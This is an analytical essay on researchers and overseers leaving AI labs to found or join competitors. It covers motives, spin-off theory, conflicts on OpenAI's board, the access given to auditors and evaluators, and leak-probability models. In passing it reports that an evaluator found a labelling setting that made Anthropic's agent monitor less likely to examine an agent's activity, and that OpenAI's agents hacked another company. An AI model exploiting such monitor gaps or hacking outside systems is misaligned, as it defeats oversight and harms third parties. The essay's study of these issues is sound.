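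Anthropic is a clear case of insider defection, since the group behind it had done much of its work on scaling at OpenAI. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark said of the scaling work. The new company planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure others to follow, and publish what it learned except for the core technical details. Amodei told investors that his team had the talent to build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost.

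Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at the leading language-model company in 2020 for a company with no product. Anthropic's success has since made them very rich, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026, but their later wealth is little evidence of why they left.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Sutskever's public statement on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 is hard to reconcile with what he had written in private. In the statement, quoted in Hetzner's (2024) *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati as its leaders. The year before, he had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show the board why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. He had concluded that Altman's conduct did not create "an environment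 conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". According to Fortune (2025), Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic that he also told colleagues he did not think Altman "should have the finger on the button". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had thought about these concerns for about a year before the board acted.

Sutskever may have changed his mind. He apologised for his part in Altman's brief removal, and an internal investigation later cleared Altman. But farewell statements are weak evidence. At the time, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested equity only if they promised never to disparage the company, and a founder about to raise money has further reasons to be polite.

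Sutskever also had a grievance over resources. He and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, and a researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for products.

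In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. Sutskever said the company might release no product until it had a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and easier to control. This fits the private documents much better than the farewell does, since he built a company without the commercial pressure he had seen at OpenAI. By January 2026 the company had released no model, and Gross had gone to Meta.

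Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She too had earlier told staff that she did not feel comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI", and she testified in the Musk case that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. These complaints support distrust and personal conflict as motives, but they do not show a disagreement about safety research. When Leike complained to her about not receiving promised computing power, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic.

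In October 2025 her company, Thinking Machines Lab, released its first product, Tinker, which helps researchers adapt open models to particular tasks. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Within about a day, reports followed that at least two other researchers were leaving. The two companies disagree about the circumstances of Zoph's exit. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who attributed the departures mostly to money and mentioned "insane packages". The same person said that an unclear product direction had frustrated some staff, though the company had recently dealt with this. Kahn and Goldman add that young companies may struggle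 to get enough chips for the research their staff want to do.

Co-founders can have quite different reasons for joining the same defection. Two founders of Thinking Machines went back to work for Altman at OpenAI after about a year, which we would not expect if distrust of him had driven all the founders out. The founder who gives interviews may care about who controls AGI, while others may follow a manager they like or take a better offer.

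### The 2026 departures from Google

David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe so far. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that four of the six people who joined as "cofounders" that September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. British company records show that an entrepreneur friend of Silver's set the company up in November 2025, two months before Silver became a director, so a rival may already be registered by the time a researcher announces a departure.

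Jeff Dean left Google with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found Discovery Loop. They want to run thousands of experiments at once and are interested in using AI to build better AI. Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, lists Alphabet among the investors and judges that the four left on good terms. Lack of recognition is an unlikely motive for Dean and Ghemawat, the only two people to hold Google's highest technical title.

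Both companies give research direction as their reason, and nothing public contradicts them. But no lawsuit has made these founders' private emails public. If we had judged Sutskever only by his farewell statement, we would have concluded that he left OpenAI happily.

### How strong is the evidence for each motive?

The table rates the public evidence for the motives of each company's founders.

| Company | Distrust of who controls AI | Safety | Research direction | Credit and status | Money | Personal conflict |
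|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong | Some | Weak | Some | Weak | Some |
| Anthropic | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Safe Superintelligence | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Ineffable Intelligence | None | None | Strong | None | Unclear | None |
| Discovery Loop | None | None | Strong | None | Unclear | None |

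Distrust and safety are hard to separate as motives. Amodei and Sutskever objected to Altman in particular being in charge of a dangerous technology. A different safety policy would probably not have satisfied them, because they doubted he would keep to it.

Founders also have reasons to present their motives as noble. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". Mowshowitz thinks that a belief in being the good guys was perhaps the main selling point in recruiting OpenAI's first staff, and that it made the company much cheaper to build. The belief may have been true, but in the 2017 email Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pushing harder on who would control AGI. The public might never have learned of this admission if Musk had not sued.

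### Disagreement as a cause of spin-offs

Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson studied spin-offs, which are companies founded by employees who leave another firm in the same industry. In *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), they reviewed evidence from several high-tech industries and found that disagreements often played a central part, although existing theories ignored them. In *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (2010), they built a theory in which strategic disagreements lead some employees to resign and start a company.

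A bonus may not keep a researcher who values a new method far more than management does. In an invented example, the researcher thinks the method is worth 140, management thinks it is worth 40, and a separate company would cost 30 to set up. The researcher expects to gain 110 by leaving. Management expects the new company to make only 10 and to take 20 from the old firm, so it will offer at most 20 to prevent the departure. In Pakes and Nitzan's model, the firm and the scientist could usually strike a deal when nobody else had the secret, because they agreed on what it was worth. In this example they disagree, and shares in the old firm don't help because the researcher believes it has chosen the wrong method.

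Klepper and Thompson found the theory difficult to build because rational people who talk to each other should not keep disagreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a version of this in 1976. If two people start from the same assumptions and fully know each other's estimates, those estimates must be equal, because each person's estimate is evidence that the other should take into account. A model of lasting disagreement must therefore relax some condition, for example by letting people give their own judgement too much weight.

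Disputes about trust are especially hard to settle by talking. A manager can address doubts about a training method by running an experiment, but a promise to be careful won't reassure someone who thinks the manager is lying. This may be why the Amodei group spent half its working time on persuasion and still failed.

In the broadest test, Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, traced the origin, location and years of production of every company that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966. He attributed the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early entrants and their many successful spin-offs. *Scaling Production* disputes this. It counts the cars each firm made as well as how long the firm survived, questions whether some of the key companies were really spin-offs, and finds that Detroit already led the industry by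 1903. This challenges Klepper's account of Detroit, but does not show that disagreement was unimportant to the people who left.

AI resembles Klepper's Detroit in one respect, because veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic founded many of the newer AI companies. Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop fit Klepper's theory most closely, if their founders' accounts are complete. Anthropic also fits, though its founders disagreed with management mostly about conduct and control, and much less about which technology would work. Thinking Machines fits poorly, because nobody has shown that Murati wanted to pursue something OpenAI had refused to do.

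Thompson and Chen's later paper, *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, may describe some of these cases better. They point out that many spin-offs set out to continue ideas that the parent firm was abandoning. Silver is betting on the method behind DeepMind's early successes, while the industry has built its main products around language models. Amodei left after deciding that OpenAI had betrayed most of its charter, and Sutskever's company, which puts research first and products later, looks a lot like early OpenAI. A project that changes its purpose may therefore lose the people who believed most strongly in the old one.

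### Who leaves without founding a rival?

Many people with the same worries left OpenAI without founding a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained by August 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated and described them as "individually giving up".

Skills and colleagues partly explain why Amodei founded a competitor and Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage did not. Kokotajlo worked on governance and Brundage on policy, so neither could have offered investors a team that knew how to train a leading model. Amodei had run the GPT-3 project, and several members of his tight-knit group of colleagues, known inside OpenAI as "the pandas", left with him, which made it much easier to found a laboratory.

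Leike is a harder case, since he had the technical skill and the reputation to raise money. He resigned within hours of Sutskever's announcement, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two weeks later he joined Anthropic. That may make him a defector too, but he did not need to start another company because one that shared his concerns already existed. Amodei had no such option in 2020, or at least did not think he had. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also joined Anthropic in May 2026.

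Researchers who left also disagreed about whether starting a better laboratory would help. Brundage wrote on leaving that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He wanted to publish freely and to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and founding another company would not have helped him do either. Kokotajlo thought that AI companies naturally come to believe that humanity would benefit if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Anyone who holds this view has reason to distrust the same belief about a company they found themselves.

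These are only a few people, and the explanations overlap. Those who know how to build models may be more likely to believe that building one will help, so we cannot tell whether Kokotajlo would have founded a company if he had led the development of GPT-3.

### "We would do it more safely"

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Kokotajlo said in June 2025 that the leading laboratories arose from one group's distrust of another. By his account, Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to spend time on safety. Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust him with so much power and founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to form Anthropic.

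Every founder in this chain could have been sincere. People know their own intentions but have to judge a competitor's from its behaviour, and they see a colleague's broken promises first-hand. A new company also has a clean record because it has not yet had to choose between a safety test and a product launch. People who doubt that they would do better mostly do not found companies, so we hear mostly from founders who are confident that they would.

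A founder can be right that their project is safer than the existing one and still increase the overall danger. Suppose the existing project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the new one would have only 10%. Replacing the old project would halve the risk, but the old project normally continues. If both run to completion and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. For the new project to leave the world no worse off, its example would have to reduce the old project's risk from 20% to about 11%. Departures may instead raise the old project's risk, because the people who leave over safety are often the ones who were arguing for it inside.

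The merge-and-assist clause was meant to solve this problem. It would have let OpenAI compete at first, then drop out in favour of a careful project that was closer to success. Amodei considered it the most important of his safety demands, and after deciding that Microsoft's veto had made it ineffective, he founded a third competitor.

Some founders, including Musk and Altman, feared that one person or company would control AGI. Brockman suggested in 2016 that many AI systems of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. On that view, an additional project is useful even if it is no more careful than the others. But more projects may raise the risk of an accident even as they spread power, so a founder has to decide whether accidents or concentrated power is the greater danger.

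Amodei replies that a careful competitor can improve the whole field. In what he calls a "race to the top," Anthropic adopts a safety practice, customers and the public come to expect it, and other companies copy it. Like Altman in 2015, he assumes that others will build the technology anyway, so staying out would mainly leave the decisions to less careful people. If that is right, the old project's 20% is the wrong starting point, because the risk without Anthropic would also include the risk from other companies.

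Competitors are not persuaded. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, accused Amodei of believing that AI is so scary "that only they should do it". Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had never said anything like that and called the accusation an outrageous lie. An OpenAI spokesperson made the more damaging claim that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships and model releases had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". If so, Anthropic has copied some of OpenAI's practices, although Amodei hoped competitors would copy Anthropic's. Only the companies' later conduct, not the founders' sincerity, can show whether competitors have copied more of Anthropic's caution than Anthropic has copied of their haste.

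## Can the people who oversee a project become its competitors?

Outsiders can tell whether a developer keeps its promises only if someone independent looks inside the company. But an overseer who sees enough to judge an AI system may also learn enough to help build another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how much access to give outside assessors as a central difficulty, and finds little consensus on how to run such assessments.

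The same problem came up in 2013 in the comments on *The Need for Human Friendliness*. The post argued that inspecting a secretive team's code at the end could not make the team safe, because good programmers could hide what they wanted in it or change a few key parts just before launch. One commenter added that the code would leave out much of what mattered. The AI would have learned many of its values and stored them in its own format, so an inspector would have to trust the tools that translated them. The commenter thought outside inspection was not completely hopeless, because the team would be working on such assurance for its own benefit. The same commenter warned that an inspector might start a competing project, and anyone who had mastered those tools would indeed understand much of the design.

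Another commenter wanted several teams to build their own systems, check each other's, and switch nothing on until they all agreed. In that scheme the overseers are competitors from the start, and each team sees the others' best ideas. The commenter worried that weaker teams would simply accept whatever the strongest one submitted.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board is the best-documented case, largely because Musk's lawsuit exposed its members' messages. At least six people who sat on it before 2024 had or later took up an interest in another AI company.

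| Board member | Left the board | Other AI interest |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | February 2018 | Ran Tesla; founded xAI in 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | Joined Anthropic's staff in 2025 |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2023 | Co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 |
| Shivon Zilis | 2023 | Senior roles at Musk's companies, including xAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2023 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
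| Adam D'Angelo | Stayed after the 2023 crisis | Runs Quora, which owns the chatbot app Poe |

Sutskever is the clearest defector among them, but his case reveals little about boards because he was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and what he could use at Safe Superintelligence came from his work in the laboratory.

Reid Hoffman co-founded Inflection, a competitor to OpenAI, while he was still on OpenAI's board. Inflection made a personal assistant called Pi, and *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) reported that it was developing large language models to compete with OpenAI's. When Hoffman resigned, Malay Mail (2023) reported that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because his investment firm was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) later reported that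 Altman had insisted on his departure. Hoffman told people that he had helped create Inflection largely for the sake of its co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

A director in Hoffman's position could learn about budgets, release plans and the terms of big contracts. Hoffman also had early access to GPT-4 and wrote a book with it before the model's public release in March 2023, so one of Inflection's founders knew how good a competing model could be months before the public did. There is no public evidence that he passed this on. But a director can hardly forget such knowledge when the other company discusses how much to spend on training.

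The knowledge Musk took from OpenAI's board was mostly about people. Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI in June 2017, while Musk was running Tesla and sitting on OpenAI's board. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes messages that appeared to show him trying to recruit more of OpenAI's staff before he left the board. The American Bazaar (2026) reports testimony from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, that Musk told 50 to 60 employees at a tense meeting in February 2018 that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. By the time Musk founded xAI five years later, the technical plans of 2017 were obsolete, but his knowledge of which people were good would have lasted longer.

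Musk also kept a source of newer information. In 2018 Zilis, who worked for him and advised OpenAI, asked whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". According to a CNN account in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Musk replied that he wanted her to stay close and that he planned to try to hire several of OpenAI's people for Tesla. Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020, and she testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director (Local News Matters, 2026). In July 2022, when a news outlet was about to reveal that Musk was the father of her twins, she told Altman and Brockman, and the board let her stay.

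OpenAI alleges that she knew of Musk's plan for a competitor before it was public. She resigned after the plan became known, writing to a friend that since he would recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". Her vote for OpenAI's $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, which Musk later attacked in court, counts against the idea that she simply acted for him. Even so, the episode shows how an overseer who never builds anything could still help someone else build a rival.

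Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and he left the board the year Anthropic began work. He became an Anthropic employee more than three years later, by which time several new generations of models had made anything he had learned on OpenAI's board out of date.

D'Angelo had the mildest conflict. Quora's Poe lets users access other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, so Quora was OpenAI's customer as well as a competitor for users. Advance knowledge of OpenAI's prices and launch dates would have helped Poe, but it would not have helped Quora build a leading model. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave the board.

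What board members could take to a competitor also depends on how much management told them. Helen Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, testified that she was "used to the board not being informed about things", including a major release. Directors who know so little pose little risk as future competitors, but they also can't oversee the project well.

### Evaluators and public bodies

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data, with the aim of automating all work. Fortune quoted Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics feared that, as with Anthropic, people from the safety community would speed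 up the technology they had worried about. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with many of the founders' arguments but thought they also made many excellent points.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that their critics accused them of work that would destroy the world, yet had no standard argument that anyone could respond to. This reply addresses whether the work is dangerous, but whether it was a betrayal depends more on what people had told Epoch believing it was a neutral observer.

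Mechanize is a weak case of insider defection. Epoch had no authority over any AI project and worked largely from public data, and Mechanize set out to supply AI companies, not to build a leading model. But Epoch also wrote FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. People who do such work learn where the best models fail and what kind of test a laboratory will pay for, which is useful to a company that sells tests and training data.

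In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before their release, and that autumn it tested models from both. Its staff could therefore learn how well one company's next model worked before the other company knew. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left government in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Her background is in policy and her work at Anthropic concerns socially useful applications of AI, so she could have contributed little to building a model, and nothing public suggests that she passed on anything about OpenAI. It would be more worrying if an institute's technical staff made the same move. People also move from companies to institutes. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an institute without such people would struggle to understand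 what a company showed it.

Evaluators may soon see even more. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside reviewers desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk team. Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that such reviewers work inside the companies continuously, with as much access as senior alignment researchers when a task requires it.

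Only some of what an embedded evaluator learns would help a competitor. In March 2026, one evaluator from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found that changing a single setting caused an agent's activity to be mislabelled, making the monitor much less likely to examine it. That could help an attacker, but it wouldn't help anyone train a better model. To judge whether a model is aligned, however, an evaluator may need to see the training process and training tasks, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge are commercially sensitive. They also expect people on site to overhear conversations and pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance.

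### How much does an auditor need to see?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits of the leading AI companies and define four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence but can still miss an undisclosed training run. Catching most concealment, including large hidden training runs, requires the third level, where several auditors spend several years with access by default to everything the company does. The fourth is for cases such as a treaty between rival powers, where auditors must assume that the company will use every chance to cheat.

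Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. This matters for a secretive project because its overseers would most want to find hidden work, and they could do so reliably only if they could see almost everything.

Even with such a view, an auditor usually understands the work less deeply than an engineer does. Pakes and Nitzan's model shows how this affects the incentive to leave. Suppose an auditor knows enough to take only 5% of the firm's $100 million revenue, compared with 40% for the scientist in the earlier example. Founding a rival, with the same $15 million in set-up costs, would lose the auditor $10 million, but joining a competitor that already has staff and hardware could still be worth up to $5 million.

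We therefore expect that most overseers who defect will join an existing competitor, unless they are rich or also know how to build the system. The OpenAI cases fit, though there are only a few. Karnofsky joined a competitor. Musk, Hoffman and Sutskever started companies, but Musk and Hoffman were rich and Sutskever knew how to build the system.

An overseer is also harder to keep loyal than an engineer. A project can give an engineer shares that the engineer loses by leaving, but Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company and that payment must not depend on the findings. These rules protect the auditor's honesty but remove the usual financial reason not to help a competitor. The audit firm can't easily replace that incentive with higher pay. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000,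 so a firm that earned this much could hardly outbid a competitor offering one of its staff several million. The firm has a strong reason to be discreet, since it could lose every client over a known leak, but an employee who leaves no longer needs those clients.

Many overseers also serve several competing companies. A few months after its work at Anthropic, METR spent six days at OpenAI with another group, Redwood Research, investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. METR has also collected answers from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities and internal use. In 2007 the economist Mariagiovanna Baccara modelled a similar problem, in which firms that outsource work risk leaking information to competitors. Brundage and colleagues mention the same concern about AI companies that share auditors.

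Such a leak need not involve dishonesty. An evaluator who has seen one company solve a problem will naturally ask the next company why it hasn't done the same, and that question reveals part of the solution. This is mostly good when the leak concerns safety methods, because a better way of monitoring agents at one company should spread to the others. But the company that was ahead loses some of its lead when the leak concerns training methods.

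### What the remedies cost

Boards usually handle a conflict of interest through recusal. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers, told Meyer that the director normally discloses the conflict, then leaves the room and does not vote when it matters. The director still knows what was said in the other meetings. Nell Minow, another governance expert, doubted that recusal could work for AI, which affects every part of a company's operations and strategy. At a company that makes only AI, a director who left whenever the subject came up would miss most of the meetings.

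Removing a director with a conflict of interest stops them from receiving new information, but the board also loses their judgement. Semafor argued that Hoffman had little incentive to leak and far more experience than most of his colleagues. OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six in the months after he left, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Semafor thought Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent the dismissal. Whether or not that would have been good, Altman had pressed for the departure of someone whose job was to oversee him. A chief executive who can decide which conflicts disqualify a director has some power to choose the overseers, even if Altman seems to have used it against an ally.

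American antitrust law restricts people from serving on the boards of two competing companies at once. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had to leave Apple's board in 2009 after the companies began to compete in smartphones. But this rule does not stop a director from resigning and immediately founding a competitor.

A cooling-off period makes an overseer wait before taking certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues cite an American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners from paid work for a bank they supervised until a year has passed. The rule keeps examiners from going easy on a future employer. It doesn't stop them from joining that bank's competitor, which is the danger with defection, so Charnock and colleagues would extend the wait to competitors of the company under review. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk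 than an employee, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. The wait would also have to cover founding a company, because a list of existing competitors would not include a new one.

A one-year waiting period is long enough if, as many researchers believe, the rest of the field would have found the same ideas within six months. It may be too short for a project whose lead rests on ideas that nobody else is close to. California also has strong laws against noncompete agreements, so a court there might not enforce a waiting period that exists only in a contract. A longer wait also makes auditing jobs less attractive, and few people have the skills to audit a leading AI company. Most of them could earn more working at one. For people moving from AI companies into auditing, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees could work on one narrow part of an audit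 under someone else's lead if a long wait would exclude too many of them.

Letting evaluators view material only on site protects files better than ideas. In patent lawsuits, reviewers read the other side's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away. European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems and work in lockable offices. An AI company can do the same, and also supply the laptops, log what evaluators open, and screen their notes before they leave.

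On-site viewing also lets the company watch its overseers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) explains that a model's owner may want to follow an evaluator's actions to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests, because it could otherwise prepare for them. Both demands are reasonable, but fully meeting one means giving up much of the other. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company controls the notes too tightly, outsiders may stop believing the findings.

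A project can also split access, so that different auditors examine different parts and none could reproduce the whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend showing some information only to a few members of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But dangerous faults often arise from how the parts interact. At Anthropic, the monitor examined only activity that other software had labelled as coming from the coding tool Claude Code, and the flaw was in the labelling. An auditor who saw only the monitor might well have approved it. Someone therefore has to combine the separate findings, and this lead auditor gains much of the overall view that the split was supposed to prevent.

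Software may eventually ease the conflict by letting auditors test a model in a sealed environment, where they get the results without seeing the model and the company does not see the tests. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method would help less with an audit that relies on staff interviews and meeting minutes, because auditors have to see that confidential material to judge it.

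## How does the risk change with the number of people who know?

Every researcher or overseer who learns a project's secrets is one more person who could use them elsewhere. The simplest way to add up the risk is to assume that insiders decide independently and that each has the same chance p of defecting in any year. One person then stays for a year with chance 1 − p. For N people to stay for t years, this has to happen Nt times in a row, so the chance of at least one defection is

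1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Suppose 50 people know the secrets for five years, and each has a 1% chance of defecting per year. The chance that they all stay is 0.99^250, or about 8%, so the project has a 92% chance of losing at least one. With 100 people, that chance rises only to 99%, but the expected number of defections doubles from 2.5 to 5.

People and years count equally in this formula, so a team of 25 that works for ten years runs the same risk as a team of 50 that works for five. Halving a project's staff therefore lowers the risk only if the work takes less than twice as long. It would probably take slightly less, because small teams spend less time on coordination, and much less if AI agents did the work of the missing staff. People who have left still count for as long as what they remember is useful.

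### Grimes's model of secrets

Nobody has measured p for a secretive AI project. The best-known attempt to estimate something similar concerns leaks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) calculated how soon large conspiracies should come to light, mainly to show that NASA could not have faked the moon landings and that drug companies could not be hiding a cure for cancer. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a secret.

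His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718 and φ (phi) is the average number of leaks per year. For φ he used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a year. He then worked backwards from three secrets that had come out:

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
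| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic methods at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

To estimate p, Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. He also used the largest plausible numbers of people and years, which lowers his estimate of p. With the lowest of the three values, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure. If p were 1%, the same limit would allow only one person.

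The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on p. For 50 people over five years, it is 0.1% if p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% if p is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, and 92% if p is the assumed 1%.

Within three days of publication, readers found a mistake in the mathematics. nmrqip (2016) explained in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that works only for a constant one. Some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead and leaves his results for groups of constant size unchanged.

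The corrected formula is necessary for AI projects because they usually grow. A project that has 20 insiders in its first year and adds 20 each year accumulates 300 person-years by the end of the fifth. With p at 0.1%, the corrected formula gives a risk of 25%. Grimes's original method would give 38%, because it counts 100 people in every year.

The corrected formula still has another problem. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in one year, even for a million people who are all certain to talk. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, points out that the exponent should be −tNp, which for small p gives nearly the same result as the formula at the start of this section. Grimes found that a moon hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance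 of exposure, but with −tNp as the exponent it would take 1.8 years.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measured time in weeks and calculated that a conspiracy of about three million people would reach a 50% chance of exposure in four weeks. Measuring time in years, the same formula gives 36 weeks, although the real risk cannot depend on the unit of time. The error is small for groups the size of an AI project. For 50 people, each with a 1% chance per year of exposing the secret, Grimes's formula gives an 86% chance of exposure over five years, while the correct figure is 92%.

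Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his formula. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that did not. If nine other secrets like the FBI's had stayed hidden for as long, we would have one leak in 30,000 person-years, and p would be about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in scientific journals.

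Grimes also makes an error in the opposite direction by overcounting the people who knew. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the PRISM case counts the NSA's entire workforce of 30,000, though perhaps only hundreds or tens knew. With 300 people, p would be a hundred times higher. In the FBI case, Grimes mentions that only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only they knew, p would be about 0.4% a year. Robbins also complains that the data include no groups of 10 or 20 people, which is about the size of a small secretive AI team.

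Grimes thought his generous staff numbers probably outweighed the bias from using only exposed secrets. He may be right, but we cannot check without knowing how many secrets remain hidden. Leakers and defectors also have different incentives. Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM and had no company that stood to profit, while a researcher who founds a rival may become rich. But few of the people who could leak a secret could also build a competing AI system.

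### A rough rate for AI laboratories

Founding a company is public, so we can at least count how often AI researchers do it. *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) lists 18 start-ups that former OpenAI employees had founded by February 2026. To turn this count into a yearly rate per employee, we need to know how many people worked at OpenAI and for how long.

Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It's Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley* gives 375 full-time employees at OpenAI soon after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* gives roughly 770 for November 2023 and 1,700 for September 2024. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* gives about 4,500 by July 2026. If the staff grew steadily between these dates, they had worked about 7,000 person-years by February 2026. That is one start-up per 390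 person-years, or 0.26% per person per year.

Many of the 18 don't compete with OpenAI. If we count only Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, the rate falls to about 0.04%. The table applies these rates to a five-year project.

| Yearly rate per person | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000409% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 1% | 6% | 22% |
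| 0.04% (three clear rivals of OpenAI) | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.26% (all 18 start-ups) | 12% | 48% | 93% |
| 1% (assumed) | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

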